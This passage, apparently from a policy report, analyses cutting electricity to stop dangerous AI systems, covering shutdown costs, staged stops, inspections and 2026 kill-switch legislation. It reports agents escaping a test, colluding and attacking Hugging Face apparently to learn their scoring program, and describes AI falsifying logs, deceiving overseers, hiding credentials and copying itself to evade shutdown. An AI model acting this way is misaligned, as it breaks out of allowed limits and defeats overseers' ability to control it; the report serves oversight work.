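Rental prices give a rough value for this time. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of GPUs in November 2026. That group includes a gaming card, the RTX 5090, which probably lowers the median. Digital Citizen gives $5.50 to $5.80 an hour for NVIDIA's B200. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for the same chip to $8.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

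The restart usually wastes more GPU time than the lost work, because all 100,000 GPUs are idle while staff restore power in groups, check the coolant loops, start the servers, test the network, and load the checkpoint. The restart times in this table are assumptions.

| | GPU-hours | At $5.45 an hour | At $8.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work alone | 25,000 | $136,000 | $213,000 |
| With a 1-hour restart | 125,000 | $681,000 | $1.06 million |
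| With a 4-hour restart | 425,000 | $2.3 million | $3.6 million |

A company that owns its GPUs, or rents them under a long contract, pays less per hour than these prices. But if it is racing a competitor, it may value a lost day at far more than a day's rental price.

If the whole site loses power, 550,000 idle GPUs cost about $3 million an hour at the lower price, or $50,000 a minute. That is within the range Malik reports for data center downtime, from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute.

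More frequent checkpoints reduce the loss, but saving takes time. Suppose each save pauses the run for a time *d* and an ordinary hardware or software failure interrupts the run once every *M* on average. If the interval between checkpoints is *T*, the run loses roughly this share of its time:

*d*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost in failures. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*dM*). If a save takes 30 seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval is about 13 minutes. An emergency cut would then destroy about 11,000 GPU-hours on average instead of 25,000. Operators choose the interval because of ordinary failures, which happen far more often than emergencies, but their choice also reduces the work lost in an emergency cut.

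### Damage from one cut and from repeated swings

No operator or manufacturer appears to have published the failure rate of AI hardware after a hard power cut. The usual concerns are that parts contract as they cool, which strains their soldered joints, and that old fans and power supplies fail when they restart. Assuming one GPU in 1,000 failed to restart, the example site would have to replace about 550, but the true rate could be much lower or higher.

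Evidence is better on repeated power swings, which are part of normal training. Jensen and colleagues say that a run with 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW while the GPUs exchange data, and that large clusters can shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* reports a NERC measurement of a 50 MW block whose load changed by nearly half its rating in about 250 milliseconds, a rate of 1.9 times its rating per second.

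These swings damage power equipment. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes how oscillating demand speeds up metal fatigue in turbine shafts. Malik reports that operators have had to replace some smoothing batteries after months or even weeks. The head of the testing company UL Solutions told Malik that cracked or worn parts can also cause electrical arcs that may damage the AI chips. One person involved in financing data centers said that some were running only about 80 percent of the time. Much of this evidence comes from interviews, some with companies that sell equipment to fix the problem, so it shows that the damage occurs but not how common it is.

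A single emergency cut adds very little to this wear. In a power trace that Jensen and colleagues used, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, or almost 4,000 times a day. An emergency cut removes more of the load than most dips do, but it happens once. Fatigue is therefore a weak reason not to cut the power in an emergency. The sudden loss of a 1 GW customer is a bigger concern for the grid. Jensen and colleagues cite an ERCOT estimate that losing 2.0 to 2.6 GW of data centers at once could destabilize the whole Texas grid.

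A software stop can cause nearly the same disturbance. If a command halts every GPU at once, most of the load disappears within a fraction of a second, even though every breaker is still closed.

### Stopping in stages

In a staged stop, staff pause the model, save a checkpoint, reduce the power gradually, and then open the breakers. Recent experiments support the gradual power reduction, though none has tested a complete shutdown.

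Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran a mix of training and other AI jobs for five days on 96 NVIDIA GPUs in London. Their software lowered the GPUs' power limits and paused less important jobs when the grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent requests. Some requests came without warning, and the software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. The software cut the cluster's power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds and by 40 percent in about a minute. It also held reductions of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. The cluster met all of the test's more than 200 power targets.

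The lead authors work for Emerald AI, which makes the software, so independent tests would make the result more credible. The cluster drew only 130 kW, as much as one rack in the 1 GW example. A controller at the 1 GW site would have to coordinate 7,700 times as much power, and a mistake could disturb the grid.

Lowering a GPU's power limit slows training but doesn't stop it. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, also from Emerald AI, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown on up to 32 GPUs. They divided the percentage fall in power by the percentage fall in training speed and averaged these ratios over several power limits. A score of 1 means that speed falls in proportion to power, and a higher score means that speed falls by a smaller percentage than power.

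Across 131 runs, the scores ranged from 1.10 to 2.67. Dense models, which use all their weights for every piece of text, had a median score of 1.27, meaning that a 30 percent power cut slows training by about 24 percent. For fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time, the median was 2.10, and the same cut slows training by about 14 percent. Under the power limits, the NVIDIA H200 chips in the test slowed their calculations but kept their memory at nearly full speed, so jobs that depended heavily on memory slowed less. Power limits are therefore useful for reducing power gradually, but a model running at three-quarters of its speed can still continue the behavior that made the operator want to stop it.

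A staged stop of the example site might go as follows. Apart from the 35-second limit for OpenAI's Control Room, the times are assumptions.

| Step | Time needed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the model | Up to 35 seconds with a system like Control Room | The model stops producing output |
| Save a checkpoint | 1 minute | The training run keeps its latest work |
| Ramp down | 5 minutes | Power plants have time to reduce output |
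| Open the breakers | Less than a second | No command to the servers can restart them |
| Stop the pumps | 10 minutes later | The coolant removes the remaining heat |

The length of the ramp depends on how fast the power plants can reduce their output. Jensen and colleagues say that a fast-adjusting gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute. Twenty 50 MW turbines supplying the site could together follow a fall in demand of 200 to 400 MW a minute, so a ramp from 1 GW to zero would take between two and a half and five minutes.

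Lowering the power gradually requires another load to replace the one that disappears when the model pauses. Meta has a program that runs meaningless calculations whenever training leaves the GPUs idle. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3 percent. An operator could use such a program to hold the power steady after the pause and then lower it in steps. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) instead proposes starting extra inference jobs when a training cluster pauses to save, then phasing them out as training resumes. The paper tested the grid's response only in simulation. In an emergency, meaningless calculations are safer than extra inference because it is risky to start more AI jobs before knowing which ones are dangerous.

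Batteries can also smooth sudden drops in power draw without help from the training software. Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype that sits between a rack and its supply and spreads the drop over 30 seconds or more. An emergency circuit would have to disconnect this battery too, and a meter upstream of the battery would show power flowing for a while after the rack had stopped.

For a planned power reduction, an operator can wait for the next scheduled checkpoint. In the model in *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026), servers may shut down only in periods that allow a checkpoint. This rule makes sense when the grid is short of power, but in an AI emergency it could leave a dangerous model running for up to half an hour to save work worth about $136,000.

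The same comparison applies even to the faster staged stop. The breakers open only after almost seven minutes, and the pause at the start works only if the software carries out the command. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pause fails and the model does $1 billion of damage in those minutes, the expected loss is $1 million, about seven times the value of the saved work. Saving a checkpoint is therefore a weak reason to delay cutting power when staff suspect that the software is compromised.

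The operator can also shut down one part of the site first. Staff could cut power to all 63 busways supplying the suspect run together, which removes about 180 MW, and then ramp down the other 820 MW in stages if they still need to. The suspect model stops immediately, and the grid loses less than a fifth of the site's load in one step.

### Other customers on the same site

Many companies rent space or servers in shared buildings. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. The model breaks into hundreds of organizations and sends the firm false logs. Cutting power to the building would stop the servers there, including those of customers unconnected to the attack.

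If the firm rents ten of the 7,700 racks in the example, cutting power to only those racks affects nobody else. A busway supplies about 22 racks, so if all ten are on one busway, opening it also cuts power to about 12 racks that belong to others. If they are on ten different busways, about 210 other racks lose power. If each rack is on a different feeder, opening all ten feeders would stop about 2,750 other racks, more than a third of the site.

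Losing a switchboard can also affect customers whose own racks still have power. Ardestani and colleagues describe an uneven mix of GPU, network, storage and ordinary server racks on Meta's power circuits. Cutting power to a network rack can disconnect GPUs in another part of the hall, and cutting power to storage can stop jobs across the building. The map that links jobs to breakers should therefore also show the shared equipment.

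Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) say in *AI Kill Switches* that a broader intervention does more collateral damage. They advise officials to find the least disruptive action that will halt the incident and to decide how they will check that it worked. In a shared building, the landlord can prepare for a narrower shutdown by giving each large tenant separate busways or separately switched racks. This costs little when the landlord assigns the space, but moving racks later is much harder. Ardestani and colleagues say that moving Meta's GPU racks would require laying new fiber and would disrupt operations.

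### Runs and services spread over several sites

A developer can divide a training run among several data centers. If the GPUs at every site exchange results at each step, cutting power to one site stalls the others until somebody restarts the run without it. If the sites work separately and combine their results only occasionally, the others can continue with little delay after one loses power.

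Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in this kind of distributed training to let many data centers act as one. They worry that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. At the power levels of the 1 GW example, 5,000 GPUs draw about 9 MW, so someone could spread the 100,000-GPU run over 20 such sites. Cutting power to one site would remove only 5 percent of the run's computing capacity, and stopping the whole run would take a coordinated order to people at all 20.

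Services that run a finished model can move even more easily. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues reduced the power of 80 GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, while a matching cluster in Chicago served the same model. A program that distributes requests detected the slowdown in Ashburn and sent more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Requests in Ashburn waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first part of an answer, and those in Chicago were delayed only briefly. The requests came from a testing tool, but commercial services distribute real ones in much the same way.

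Automatically rerouting requests when a site fails improves reliability but can undermine an emergency stop. If the operator cuts power in Ashburn without telling the program that distributes requests, the program may treat the cut as an ordinary fault and keep the model available from Chicago. To prevent this, staff have to block the model at every site before they cut power at one, or cut power at all sites at once. Neither approach would affect copies of the model outside the operator's control.

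### Unplugging only the AI chips

An operator or government could also cut power to the AI chips alone and leave ordinary servers, storage and network equipment running. Websites and databases in the same building would stay up, and investigators could still read the stored logs. This approach would help most during a long suspension of AI work, when shutting down the whole building for weeks would be too costly.

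On current hardware, cutting power to "only the chips" means cutting power to at least a whole server tray. In NVIDIA's GB200 design, the same tray holds the GPUs and the processors that control them. A 72-GPU rack has 18 such trays, so the example site has almost 140,000. If 50 technicians each pulled out one tray a minute, they would need 46 hours. Opening the rack breakers first and then unplugging the racks' power cables by hand would be much faster, and nobody could turn the unplugged racks back on remotely.

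Someone outside the company may then want proof that the chips are off. Scher and Thiergart examine ways for countries to check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They say inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing security cameras right away if countries give them access. The cameras would mainly show that no chips leave the building, but inspectors could also use them to watch for anyone reconnecting a rack.

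Inspectors can show that a large part of the site is off by checking a random sample of racks. If 1 percent of the 7,700 racks were secretly running, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one rack were running, they would have to check about 7,300 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore enough to rule out a large training run on the site, but not a single running copy of a model.

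Power readings can narrow the search. Meta's plan for its 150 MW site allotted about 118 MW to the GPU racks and the rest to networks, storage, cooling and other equipment. In the same proportion, a site with 1 GW of AI racks would have about 270 MW of other load. Five thousand hidden GPUs would add only 3 percent to that, which ordinary changes in cooling on a hot day could easily mask. Inspectors would therefore need meters on the panels or busways, where the reading should be zero and even a few running racks would be noticeable.

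The position and type of meter also matter. Ardestani and colleagues found that power readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks were consistently too high, while sensors on the panels were more accurate. A power supply also sends no reading once it loses electricity, so a remote inspector can't tell a shutdown from a broken or disconnected sensor. A panel meter with its own supply can still report zero when the racks are off.

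It is much harder to tell from power readings what a running chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart call this "likely difficult" when a well-funded government is trying to hide its work, but they say temporary access to the code might make it feasible. The calculations in Meta's smoothing program can make an idle GPU draw hundreds of watts, and a government could run similar ones to disguise the power pattern of a forbidden training run.

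If the aim is only to prevent large training runs, inspectors could leave the chips on and limit the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. The chips in a group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger updates that distributed training needs with other groups. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. But a dangerous model that was already trained could keep running inside one group, so stopping it would still require cutting the power or shutting it down in software.

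## What a power cut can stop, and who can order one

A power cut stops an AI model only on the hardware that loses power. How much this achieves depends on whether the model is still training at one site, answering users from many sites, or running on computers its developer doesn't control.

### Training runs, public services and outside copies

A training run at one site is the easiest workload to stop. The developer knows which building it occupies, and cutting power downstream of the batteries and generators ends it in a fraction of a second. But the saved checkpoints survive, and the run can resume from them. To keep it stopped, somebody has to guard the breakers and the drives that hold the checkpoints, including any backup copies at other sites.

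A finished model in public use usually runs at many sites, so cutting power at one leaves it available from the others. The developer can reach all of its sites with a software command, which makes software the better first choice. Cutting power is more useful as a backup for a site where the command fails. If a model runs at 30 sites and staff confirm that it has stopped at 29, they need to cut the power at only one.

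Copies outside the developer's control are the hardest to stop. A developer may publish a model's weights, license them to another company or lose them to a thief. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that it becomes very challenging to prevent a model's use once malicious actors or the public have its weights. Cutting power to every building the developer owns wouldn't affect those copies. Authorities would have to find every copy, because a single one is enough to keep the model in use. With an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of 20 copies, they would have about a 12 percent chance of finding them all.

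A power cut can stop a model's weights from being copied out of a data center only if it comes before the copying finishes. Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the copying takes about nine days. Staff have to notice the problem, decide what to do and cut the power within that time.

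An AI agent, a program that uses a model to take actions, may move much faster. It can be tiny compared with the model, so it could copy itself to another computer in seconds, but it would still need access to a running model. Colgan and colleagues say that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. They consider cutting the power unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and order a shutdown.

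### Easy for one building, hard for many

Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, thinks cutting the power is easy when an AI system is in one building. Barnett and colleagues are similarly optimistic about systems confined to data centers. They rate how ready various technologies are for halting dangerous AI work. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

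| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspect data centers periodically or monitor them continuously | High |
| Control AI work at the data center, for example with kill switches for chips | High |
| Move AI chips into a small number of registered data centers | Medium |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Track chips through secure features in the hardware | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |
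| Make models that run only on specific hardware | Low |

The three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a halt to advanced AI development, and they call the ratings preliminary. A high rating means only that the technology exists, so a data center may still have no usable shutdown control. Still, the ratings plausibly show that the measures that apply to a known building are mostly ready, while several of those that would help with copies elsewhere are not.

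Critics object that the word "switch" is misleading because a model can be spread widely and many people have to make decisions before anything turns off. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds, because he expects AI systems to have advantages in hacking and persuasion that they could use against the control systems and the people in charge of them.

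Vermeer and the critics can both be right, because cutting power to one building is a much smaller task than stopping a model everywhere. The outcome depends on whether a dangerous model is still confined to known buildings when somebody decides to act. Governments can make a shutdown more like Vermeer's case if they require developers beforehand to keep the most capable models in a few registered data centers. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking AI hardware internationally soon, because tracking will get harder the longer they wait.

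### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's working systems, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. In the introduction to Christiano's lectures, Wiblin adds that the agents took over the cluster running their evaluation. In such a situation, staff might not be able to trust a software command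 sent through the cluster.

Cutting power to the servers that ran the agents' models would probably have stopped the attack while it was under way. But the attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers only on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The people who could have cut the power apparently didn't know they had a reason to until a week after the attack ended, so better monitoring would have helped far more than a faster way to cut the power.

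### Would people hesitate?

Critics of emergency stops often object that the people in charge would wait too long to use them. Those people could lose money, customers or their jobs if they stopped a valuable system on weak evidence. Colgan and colleagues list this among the reasons a shutdown might get as far as cutting grid power. A developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

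Data center fires offer some evidence about how people behave when they have to cut the power. In Strasbourg, the order to cut it came 23 minutes after the first fire alarm, and carrying it out took another 52 minutes. But everyone could see that the fire was real, while an operator would have much less to act on if an AI system falsified its logs.

The Hugging Face attack is also weak evidence that companies hesitate, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI paused some of its research once it found out. Companies may hesitate more when a pause would shut down a product that customers pay for.

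Incentives can delay a shutdown even if everyone involved is calm and well informed. The threshold for a worthwhile stop, *C*/(*L* + *C*), weighs the cost *C* of a needless stop against the whole loss *L* that a necessary one prevents. But a company may bear only a share *s* of that loss, with the rest falling on other people. Its own threshold is then

*C*/(*sL* + *C*)

Suppose a needless power cut costs the company $2 million and a real incident would do $1 billion of damage. If the company counts all the damage, it should cut the power once the chance of an emergency reaches about 1 in 500. If it expects to pay for only 1 percent of the damage, it does better financially by waiting until the chance reaches 1 in 6. Making companies liable for more of the harm or making false alarms cheaper lowers that threshold.

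An operator can also set a default for when nobody makes a decision in time. For example, staff could be required to cut the power unless someone shows within a fixed time that an alarm is false. OpenAI has a similar 30-minute rule for pausing suspect activity. Under such a rule, anyone who can fake an alarm may be able to cause an outage, so it suits a brief software pause better than a power cut that could stop an entire building.

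A hostile AI system might also cause the hesitation. Colgan and colleagues point out that it could persuade, deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data that shows nothing wrong. Several safeguards might therefore fail together because of the system's actions rather than by chance. An independent power meter and a person instructed to act on its reading would make it harder for the system to prevent a shutdown in this way.

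### Brown University's six steps

Colgan and colleagues' paper, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on October 28, 2026, examines how American officials could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. The paper places a power cut last in a six-step ladder because it is the least precise and most costly step.

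| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
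| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center's landlord | One missed connection can be enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site on, or the agent uses computers abroad |

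In tests, AI agents have already shown signs that they can evade monitoring, and have acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about. These abilities threaten the first two steps.

In the paper's main scenario, a medium-sized firm's adapted model breaks into hundreds of organizations, including utilities and hospitals, from a shared data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut it down. The agent creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond.

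Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. Officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization, but in a smaller one they would probably follow the law, and the harm could continue during the delay. If the companies involved refused to act, the researchers think a court order would be the realistic option, with disconnection from the grid as a weak fallback.

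The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the agent may be hard to locate. For instance, an attack may appear to come from a compromised hospital server while the model directing it runs in another state. Investigators would have to trace the attack through accounts and cloud companies before they knew which building to disconnect. The sites that could run a model are also smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

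A power cut can also fail because on-site backup power keeps the hardware running. Officials may cause further delay if they disagree about which agency has authority, as may a utility or landlord that wants a clear order before it disconnects paying customers who have done nothing wrong.

The scenario also allows an easier solution than disconnecting the grid. Once somebody has identified the firm's racks, the landlord of the shared data center can open their breakers, which are downstream of the backup power. If the landlord cooperates, this could take minutes. The gap in the law therefore matters most when the landlord refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems. These are fewer cases than the paper's conclusion might suggest, but a hostile AI system would have a strong reason to cause one of them.

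### The order that made Anthropic disable two models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic disabled the two models, Mythos and Fable, in software, without cutting their power.

Officials were concerned about the models' hacking abilities. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the department had "awkwardly" used an export law to keep the models from the public for a time, according to the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the BBC in June that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake.

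The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and could still control access to its models. This was a shutdown by the developer, the third step on the Brown ladder. The case doesn't show what the government could have done if the company had refused, or if copies had already been running elsewhere.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create a specific power to order such a shutdown. The draft text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so work on the bill must have begun before that disclosure. The BBC describes the bill as a response to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) also links the two. The incident probably gave the bill urgency and publicity.

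The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider a graduated system that starts with measures such as slowing a model or reducing its computing power, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether users could move to a backup system or an earlier model.

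The secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Before making that decision, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Any of these would qualify as an incident:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
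- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would check the company's compliance through an audit, electronic records, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

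A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its being issued. The order would stay in force during both the request and the appeal, so a company couldn't delay a shutdown by suing, but a mistaken order could harm users for weeks.

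Violating an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The bill generally covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. For the smallest of these, $20 million is almost 15 times its average daily revenue of $1.4 million. A company that earned $20 billion would take in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than shutting down its main product. The bill also lets the attorney general sue a company. This would be slower, but the court could issue an order backed by stronger sanctions.

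The definition of an incident excludes events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In such a case, a company could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that escape from a test always counts as an incident.

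The bill also fits the Brown scenario badly. The medium-sized firm running the agent might not be covered, because it might earn less than $500 million from it. Its landlord, which only rents out space, probably wouldn't be covered either. The original developer could be covered but had no control over the hardware. Homeland Security could change the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule, which might close part of this gap, but not during the first hours of an emergency.

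The bill does not require a company to install breakers, cable cutters or other physical equipment, or to practice a shutdown. A company could comply with an order by cutting power, but a software system like OpenAI's Control Room appears closer to what the bill requires.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Reason that officials were very unlikely to be able to use a federal kill switch law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. The delay before OpenAI identified its own agents supports his point about speed. He also worries that a legal minimum could become a false baseline of safety, with companies doing only what the rules require. That is a good reason to test whether companies' shutdowns work, but a less convincing reason to have no minimum, since companies currently have no legal duty to be able to shut their models down.

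### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants to leave the decision to companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch and would make the model's developer responsible for using it. On September 16, 2026, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

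Paul said that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's objection is strongest where a sudden stop could hurt someone, as in a hospital. Requiring a fallback would reduce some of that danger. Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a power it could misuse, but it leaves the decision with the company, which may wait because of its own costs.

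Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act with four others in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The secretary could act before any damage occurred, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires the government to determine that an incident has already happened. Acting earlier could prevent more harm, but officials would have to rely on weaker evidence.

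The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for discovering, tracking and controlling AI agents. The guidelines could help investigators find the accounts and servers a dangerous agent is using, but they wouldn't give anyone authority to turn the servers off.

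### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026, directed state agencies to report by November 16 on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order didn't impose a switch or give anyone the power to use one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required one. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of position to growing public alarm about AI.

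The resulting report goes much further than the order. It recommends letting the state require an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate the incident and update its safety guidance.

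The developer would be responsible for containing a problem first, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't act. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), large developers would also have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours. That could matter more than the shutdown power, because the state has to know about an incident before it can respond.

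California's proposal also comes closest to requiring drills. Companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and users' access. Independent experts would regularly test the procedures to check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The newspaper adds that, according to the report, models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable.

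Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due back on December 7. None of the California or federal shutdown proposals had become law by late November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

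| Measure | Who could order a stop | Equipment or tests | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Technical ability to stop models; no physical equipment or drills | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer itself | A kill switch | Fast passage blocked in the Senate |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of commerce | Audits and safety assessments | Introduced in the House |
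| California's September order | Nobody | None; it requested a feasibility report | Signed; report published |
| California's November recommendations | State officials | Demonstrated ability to stop models; regular independent tests | Legislation drafted |

### Who controls the breakers

Colgan and colleagues criticize policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out the decision. This criticism largely applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which specifies the official, the evidence and the fines, but not who would open a breaker if the developer's software failed. California's plan for regular tests addresses part of the criticism, but testing a software command doesn't show that staff can cut the power.

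A law could instead give the duty to data center operators, who control the breakers whether or not they developed the model. A proposed UK amendment takes this more direct approach by addressing data center shutdowns. Even then, a shutdown order would work quickly only if the building's staff knew which feeds and batteries to disconnect and had practiced doing it.

Utilities are a less suitable target because a site can comply with Texas Senate Bill 6 by switching to its generators, which would leave the model running.
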